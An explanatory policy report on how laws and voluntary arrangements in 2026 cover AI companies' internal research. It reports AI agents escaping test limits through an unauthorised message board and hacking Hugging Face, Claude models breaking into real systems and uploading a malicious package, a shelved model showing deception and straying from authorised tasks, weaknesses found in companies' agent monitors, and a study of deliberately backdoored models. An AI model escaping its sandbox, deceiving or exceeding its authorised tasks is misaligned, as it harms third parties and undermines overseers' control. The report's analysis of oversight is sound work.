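OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. California and New York name internal use in their laws, but the AI Act does not, and Pistillo, who works for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls its coverage an open question. The memo's argument that the Act covers most internal use goes roughly like this:

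1. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service, which includes supplying one for its "own use in the Union".
2. To do useful work inside the company, a model generally has to be part of such a system, with access to computers, code and other tools.
3. Under Recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once the company builds it into its own system and puts the system into service.
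4. The exemption for science does not apply, because a general-purpose model has many uses and improving commercial models is product development.

Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law to separate science from product development. That law treats laboratory experiments on less than a tonne of a substance a year as scientific research. Pistillo acknowledges that size is a poor guide, since the particle collider at CERN is enormous but is still used for pure science. Purpose is not a clear guide either, because a discovery about how models learn might begin as science and end up in the next product.

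Step 3 is the weakest. Under the same recital, the model rules do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidance follows that wording. A company could therefore argue that an AI research assistant is not essential, because its staff could have designed the next product without it. The Commission could reply that the staff would have taken years longer, an argument that gets stronger as AI does more of the research. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

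### The Commission's powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission says it will try technical discussions with companies first.

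The EU has postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

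The Commission does not appear to have fined a model developer under the Act yet. Four months is a short time for an investigation, but campaigners had hoped for an early example. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its safety team, and the Commission had asked for 38 more to help with enforcement. President Trump has threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies, which gives the Commission a political reason for caution.

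### A model that never leaves the company

Suppose a San Francisco company earns $10 billion a year from its existing models. It trains a much more capable model with 10²⁷ calculations and gives it only to its own researchers, some of whom work in New York and Paris. They use it to design a successor.

In California, the company must assess the danger under its own published framework and review the result before it uses the model extensively. Every three months, or on the schedule it has chosen, it sends the disaster agency a summary of the risks of internal use, which a few officials would see but the public would not. SB 53 expressly lets the agency pass incident reports to the legislature and the federal government, but it has no such clause for these summaries.

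SB 53 gives nobody the power to order a company to stop its research. If the company's framework promises a pause at some level of danger and the company continues anyway, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. State prosecutors might also seek a court order under general laws against unlawful business practices. But the court would most likely order the company to follow its framework or file its reports, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes dangerous research illegal in itself.

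From January, New York's new office would also receive the summaries, because part of the work happens in the state. The state's law would not apply if the company kept both the model and its users out of New York.

In the EU, the company and the Commission would first argue over whether the model is on the market. If the Commission won, the company would have to notify the Commission, test the model and reduce its risks, and could face a fine of up to $300 million. An order to reduce the risks might in practice stop some of the research in Paris. The Commission's express powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model concern its availability on the market, so they would have little effect on a model nobody can buy.

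If the company won, the Commission might hear about the model only through the successor. Companies that follow the code must outline how they plan to develop a released model further, including with the help of other AI models. By the time the Commission heard about the model, the research that worried people might be over.

A start-up in the same position would have to report even less. If it had investors but no customers, its revenue would be far below $500 million, and it would not have to send summaries to either state. Safe Superintelligence announced when it was founded in 2024 that it would release no product before it had built a safe superintelligence. A revenue test suits companies that sell products but is a poor way to find those that only do research.

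SB 1047 would have covered both companies if their training costs were high enough. They would have needed a shutdown plan before training a model and a risk assessment before using it to design its successor. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop them.

### Is disclosure a useful first step?

Supporters of SB 53 saw it as a "critical first step", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. There is a good case for that view, because officials know little about unreleased models, and rules they write without that knowledge are likely to be bad. Many companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but the legislature found their reporting inconsistent. SB 53 turns those promises into legal duties and makes it illegal to mislead people about catastrophic risk. After a few years of reports, legislators should be better able to write sensible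 limits.

That depends on the reports reaching legislators. California's first annual summary is not due until 2027, and it will contain anonymized, combined information about incidents but not about internal use. The history of these bills also makes a second step seem less likely, since California and New York both began with a ban on unsafe releases and ended with disclosure requirements.

Critics can also say that disclosure does not give the government control over what a company does. A company could truthfully report that its model might escape and then legally keep using it. An official who read the report could ask the company to stop. The company might agree, but probably not if it thought a pause would let a competitor take the lead.

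Defenders would reply that disclosure changes companies' behaviour even when no official orders them to change. Executives who have described a danger in writing will find it harder to claim they didn't know about it if someone sues them later, and employees can compare what the company does with what it has promised. Officials also can't make much use of a power to stop research if they don't know what research is under way.

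This is a good argument for requiring disclosure, but not for relying on it alone. Lawsuits over damage come too late to prevent a catastrophe. SB 1047 combined reporting with a fairly modest power to stop dangerous work, since the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge. Either state's legislature could add that power to its law and let the attorney general use a company's own reports as evidence. New York would be the better place to try it, because it will have a specialist office to read the reports, while California sends them to an agency that mainly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes.

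## Research inside AI companies in 2026

In the summer of 2026, when California's law was already in force, models under test at several AI companies broke into other organisations' computers. Over the next few months, these companies let in outside evaluators, held back one model and postponed training another, though no law required them to. Public bodies used the powers they had, mainly to request information.

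### Models that got out of their tests

In July several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board. They then hacked Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs a parliamentary committee on science and technology, described the episode in a letter to Britain's AI minister, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

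Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its Claude models during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did. Meta confirmed a similar case in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google confirmed another in September, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

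The companies generally found out too late to prevent the damage, and the public found out after they did. On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of worrying behaviour under a new voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The reports covered behaviour the company had observed over the previous six months, so some of the news could have been months old.

Weak monitoring is one likely reason for slow detection. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models. Its *Updates* lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. METR found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic in March and reported more at OpenAI in October, after one of its employees had worked there with someone from Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

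### METR's staff at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that these tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model. Apollo wanted evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

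Anthropic promised this in September, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

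Six METR employees received company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company cannot veto METR's reports, but it can redact information in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Сизов (2026) describes these terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* and reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station inside the largest banks.

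### Narrower terms at OpenAI

OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Apollo will look for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for misbehaviour that the company's own checks missed. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work.

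The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with the two OpenAI pilots whose conditions are best documented.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Right to publish | Yes, with no company veto | Two reports, with limits on using what employees say | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
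| What the company can redact | Agreed categories of information | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Length | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks, with a follow-up planned for 2027 |

No law gives any of these evaluators a right to stay, so either company can end an arrangement by declining to renew it. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff members and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, can report which requests OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

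That committee will receive Transluce's full findings, but the public will get nothing on the models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones outsiders know least about.

Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that nobody had access to Slack, where OpenAI's employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

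Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. That is much less than Altman promised although, as Mowshowitz pointed out, nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this. The right to describe the restrictions is useful because it lets readers judge how far to trust a favourable report.

### How fast was Anthropic's research moving?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the most informative outside study so far of research inside an AI company. It examined whether AI was speeding up the work of making better AI. When each model helps to build a more capable successor, the process is called recursive self-improvement. The worry is that development could then move too fast for anyone to check.

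METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

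The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Different ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors'. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

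METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added about 0.8 and everything else about 0.2. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" there.

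News coverage left out some of this. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers, and METR was unsure how much the scores indicated about messier real-world work.

### What METR could not publish

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of bottlenecks and forecasts of future progress. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other AI developers. The redaction terms for this study covered any non-public information, which made them broader than the terms Anthropic announced in October.

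Other experts therefore cannot check the conclusion properly. This matters more because the evidence is unclear. METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check by METR of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The check ended halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Its result would have been very useful for judging whether that division matched Anthropic's public concern about safety.

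Even so, METR found things the public could not have. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. In the confidential version, the company gave a best estimate slightly under double and considered a higher figure plausible. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private report's indicators.

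In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This was METR's second review of Anthropic's reasoning on the subject. The first, METR (2026), found in May that the evidence in the company's February report did not support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence supported it.

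Outsiders can use public data to estimate how much AI development is speeding up, but they need internal data to test those estimates. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress. In July, a METR researcher, Kwa (2026), based an estimate on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Using standard economic models and assuming the code was of similar quality, Kwa estimated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

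### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually good score for one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

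In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's senior leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. Google released more models between October and late November, and AI might also be doing a lot of useful work while progress stays on trend, if each improvement is harder to find than the last. One of the accounts might also be wrong, and outsiders have no equivalent of METR's study to help them decide. Google's situation may also differ from Anthropic's, in which case regulators could not assume that a finding about one company applied to another.

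### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

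Outsiders can't settle this dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. A company has to be able to punish leaks, and outside evaluation would be impossible if nobody could trust the people involved to keep secrets. But whichever side is right, other employees may well become more careful around evaluators, and Von Arx told NPR that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

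SB 53 protects some safety staff who report serious dangers to officials or managers, but the law would not clearly protect an employee who reports them to an outside evaluator instead.

### Companies that slowed themselves down

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had failed to meet the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the problems included more deception and trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

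On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced three measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

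In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project gave a median estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's smaller experiments and other companies' work continue in the meantime. The delay does almost nothing to slow AI down, but it could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to fix its security.

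The 14-day wait is short, and Anthropic can currently drop it at any time, but it applies to internal use, which product laws mostly don't cover. A legislature could adopt a similar rule with a longer wait and a requirement to finish certain tests first.

Britain's experience showed that other governments could add little oversight. An MP asked whether ministers had talked to the United States about Anthropic's release pause, or about proposals to let the US government halt AI development. On 3 December the minister replied that the two governments were in regular contact on AI, but did not say whether they had discussed either subject (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). The minister also said that Britain's AI Security Institute continued to test the most capable models before release, but this testing depends on the companies' cooperation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency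 concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a British safety institute.

### Subpoenas, share sales and Parliament

Consumer law was the strongest public power used on the companies. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

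A subpoena is a legal order, so the companies cannot simply decline it as they could an evaluator's request. But the commission is looking for unfair or deceptive business practices. It could act if a company misled customers about its safety testing, or if a practice caused them substantial harm that they couldn't reasonably avoid. An experiment that stays inside the laboratory doesn't involve customers, so it can't mislead or injure them.

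The commission's remedies can, however, include deleting research results. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' photos. A similar order against an AI company would be drastic, and the commission would first have to prove a violation or reach a settlement.

Anthropic disclosed more information because it planned to sell shares to the public. Companies that do this must tell investors about the main risks, and investors can sue over important false statements. An October filing disclosed that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). On 10 November, five days after METR's study came out, Anthropic amended its filing to say that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress.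 It based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Securities law gives a company a strong reason to disclose risks accurately, but it exists to protect investors' money. A company may therefore say little about a risk that would hurt the public more than its shareholders. Once the company has properly disclosed a danger, securities law lets it continue the work.

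British MPs sought evidence directly from AI companies, summoning OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing in September (Koopman, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*). In November Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for an unredacted copy of METR's report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland accepted that withholding the material "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

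Byrne replied the same day, asking in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026) for a confidential copy by 11 December. This was a good answer to Anthropic's objection about helping competitors, because a committee can read a document without publishing it. Commons committees can formally demand papers but have little practical power to punish a refusal, especially by a company based abroad.

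### Is expert access better than public review?

The best argument for giving experts access is that it worked quickly. METR published its findings a week after its staff finished at Anthropic, while the White House's pathogen policy was more than ten months late. Few officials could have done this analysis, and a public hearing could not have examined the confidential data. METR's work also reaches elected politicians, as when its president gave written testimony to the US Senate on AI agent incidents in September.

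Critics reply that a company can withdraw or narrow access it gives voluntarily. Anthropic narrowed access when it dropped the check on computing power. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies, which puts an evaluator in an uncomfortable position even if it never holds anything back. Money is less of a problem, since METR secured about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August and doesn't need the companies' fees.

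Anthropic's comparison with bank inspectors supports the critics more than the company. A bank inspector works for a regulator, and the bank cannot refuse entry or cancel an awkward line of inquiry. If the inspector finds something dangerous, the regulator can order the bank to change it. METR can only publish what it found, minus the redactions. Apollo Research's own *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if they carry little weight in companies' decisions.

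The critics are right about accountability, but replacing METR with a government office would not by itself provide it. Britain's AI Security Institute is a public body with expert staff, and it still needs the companies' cooperation. METR and the institute both lack a legal right to see the research and someone with the power to act on what they find. A law could provide these and still let METR's staff do the work. Some bills in Congress would place auditors in laboratories.

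## Bills in Congress to ban or license advanced AI, 2026

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). The bill would make it a crime to build AI that surpasses human thinking, and would halt work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Both measures would apply to privately funded work, taking from companies some decisions that auditors can only report on.

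Congress has not passed the bill and has only a few weeks left to do so. If the bill is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Its wording still matters because Casar has cited it as the model for a narrower bill.

### How the bill defines superintelligence

A system could count as superintelligent either by exceeding human cognitive ability or by being capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

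Both tests are hard to apply. The first depends on which humans the system is compared with, since a model might outperform the average adult at law and medicine but do worse than the best specialist in each. The second describes something nobody can safely test in full, so evaluators could test only parts of it, such as hacking or designing a pathogen, and then guess how well the system would combine them.

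*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar issued on 3 September, had set a lower threshold. It covered AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Including modifiable systems is sensible because a company could otherwise disable a few abilities and let its customers restore them.

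Other bills define similar terms differently. S. 2604, a 2025 Senate bill on defence planning, defines artificial general intelligence as AI that could match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracking site. Most people in the field consider this the stage before superintelligence. A loose definition does little harm in S. 2604, which would only have a committee study the subject, but it matters more in S. 5493, under which people could go to prison. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, another Senate bill, has a stricter definition of superintelligence that includes long periods of autonomous operation as well as superhuman performance, according to CongressDocket, another tracking site.

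President Trump said in September that he would call AI in general "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that the agency updated on 30 September 2026, uses the phrase for its ordinary work on testing and standards. Congress can define the word however it likes in a law, but a voter who hears about a ban on superintelligence might now reasonably think it covers all AI.

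### The "precursor" traits

The bill would also ban some systems that fall well short of superintelligence. Del Schlangen explained in the libertarian magazine Reason in November that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of them.

A system has the first trait if it can "automate or greatly accelerate the process of artificial intelligence research and development", whether or not anyone uses it to do so. Other traits include hacking into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions.

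These prohibitions would close several gaps in the state and European laws. The ban on deployment expressly includes internal use, so a company could not avoid it by keeping a model to itself. A start-up with no revenue would break the law as soon as it developed a banned system, and its investors would break the law by funding it. Someone who stole a copy of a banned model would also break the law by possessing it.

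### A pause, a department and prison

For advanced AI in general, the bill provides a temporary pause followed by a kind of licensing:

1. Companies stop developing the most advanced systems.
2. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence writes safety rules, with advice from a board of experts.
3. Companies that want to develop an advanced system submit their plans to the department first.
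4. They get the department's final approval before releasing the system to the public.

The department's control over training would depend largely on its rules for the plans. It might not require plans to be approved, as California's SB 1047 did not for safety protocols, or it might reserve the power to refuse them, as the British regulator can refuse applications for embryo research licences.

According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also have to monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk, a government technology news site, explains as forced dissolution.

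The pause would last until the rules were in place, which could take a long time. The Department of Homeland Security opened within about two months of Congress creating it in November 2002, but it was mostly a merger of existing agencies. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to hire many of its experts from companies that pay far more than the government does.

The president could also lengthen or shorten the pause. A president who opposed the department could leave its top posts empty, and the pause would continue, much as IVF research lost its federal funding when nobody appointed an Ethics Advisory Board. But a president who wanted the pause to end could appoint people who would write weak rules quickly.

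### What counts as automating AI research?

The first trait is the hardest to interpret, because AI companies already use AI in much of their research. The *Technical primer*, published on 30 November by Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, describes AI agents that write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge the results. The institute calls this "AI R&D automation" and uses "recursive self-improvement" for the version in which no human has to intervene.

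Anthropic has reported that by August its systems were completing 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision, according to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days.

S. 5493 uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so much would depend on how a court read the word "automate". On a narrow reading, a system would count only if it could run the whole research process by itself. Current systems probably can't, since METR found that AI still needed human help with the most important parts of model training at Anthropic.

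On a broad reading, the ban would cover any system that automates any part of the research. That would make Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models illegal, along with some much older and simpler software, such as AutoML, a system Google described in 2017 that designed neural networks automatically. It would be absurd to send anyone to prison for having a copy of AutoML.

The sponsors' announcement of the bill supports the broad reading. In the press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A prosecutor could quote this statement, though it would not bind a judge.

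The phrase "greatly accelerate" is vague without a number. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had found a way to cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1%, which is too small a gain to count as great acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

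If Congress adopted Anthropic's threshold, prosecutors would struggle to prove a violation. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and even METR, with months of inside access, could say only that the pace had roughly doubled.

Anthropic's threshold also measures the progress of a whole company, while the bill applies to the capacity of a single system. A model might greatly speed up research at a company with plenty of chips but do very little for one without them. Its capacity also depends on its tools, since a model that can only answer questions becomes much more useful to researchers once it can run code. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank commenting in June on a different proposal for federal rules, noted that there is no agreed way to evaluate recursive self-improvement or loss of control.

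### Crimes without intent

According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious and unjustified risk. Anyone who trains a leading model knows it may be better at AI research than the last one, and many companies hope it will be. Researchers might therefore commit a crime by starting a training run without knowing how it would turn out.

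Supporters of the bill might accept that, because the bill is meant to stop such runs. But on the broad reading of "automate", someone who downloaded a free model last year and still has it on a laptop might already possess a banned system. Supporters would find it harder to defend prosecuting that person.

Courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law for this reason. That part covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury. A defendant could make a similar argument about traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, although the bill's list of six traits makes it more specific than the sentencing law.

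Congress could narrow the ban by following the 2026 pathogen policy, which applies only where a listed outcome might also seriously harm society. If the AI bill required a realistic chance of serious harm as well as a listed trait, it would plainly exclude AutoML. Reviewers would still argue about borderline cases, as they do in biology, but fewer of those cases would involve harmless systems.

### Safety research that the ban might stop

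Read literally, the ban would also cover some research meant to make AI safer. In January 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere published a study of models they had trained to deceive. The models wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The finding was useful, but the researchers had to build deceptive models to reach it.

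Evaluators would have a similar difficulty, because they have to run a model to find out whether it can help design a weapon. If it can, the developer possesses a banned system, and the test has provided evidence for a prosecution. This would give companies a reason to test less thoroughly.

AI systems that do safety research would also be hard to separate from those that make AI more capable, because both have to design experiments, write code, train small models and interpret the results. A model good enough to take over much of the safety work would almost certainly meet the broad version of the first trait.

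The sponsors evidently expect some people to handle dangerous systems lawfully, since they want the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. An explicit permit for approved projects would make this workable. The law could also give developers a short period to report a dangerous result and secure the model, much as the pathogen policy gives scientists 24 hours to report. A general exemption for safety research would be a mistake, because any company could call its work safety research.

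### Objections, and the sponsors' replies

On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, ITIF (2026) called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" that would delay medical breakthroughs and keep costs higher for American families. Casar has since said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he too is excited about medical breakthroughs. His reply works for specialised medical software that has none of the listed traits, but is less convincing for general models, which scientists increasingly use and which the sponsors say have some of those traits.

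Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, objected for different reasons. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepted that a pause, perhaps for several years, might be necessary, and repeated his support for a federal AI agency. But he opposed a ban that was both permanent and limited to one country. The sponsors answer that the bill directs the government to seek international agreements. The objection to permanence is harder to answer. Congress can repeal any law, but it acts slowly, and a ban with no expiry date would stay in force long after the reasons for it had gone unless a majority voted to lift it. An expiry date would meet this objection, but the ban might then lapse through neglect.

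Schlangen's broadest objection is that the bill punishes systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. This objection is weaker than his complaints about the drafting, because American law already restricts who may keep the most dangerous pathogens before any harm occurs. If a superintelligent system could disempower humanity, a law that applied only after it had done so would be useless. People who consider that danger remote will naturally think the ban does more harm than good.

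Even some campaigners for AI safety did not fully support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but called for "a more measured approach". But several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who thought the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

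The sponsors mainly argue that the companies' own leaders have warned of the danger. Sanders told reporters that if those leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build anything more advanced. Casar added that no other industry sets its safety rules through voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for regulation, but it does not show that a ban would work better than licensing.

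### A narrower ban on recursive self-improvement

On 6 November, the day after METR published its study of Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In an interview released five days later, he said that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might win some Republican support.

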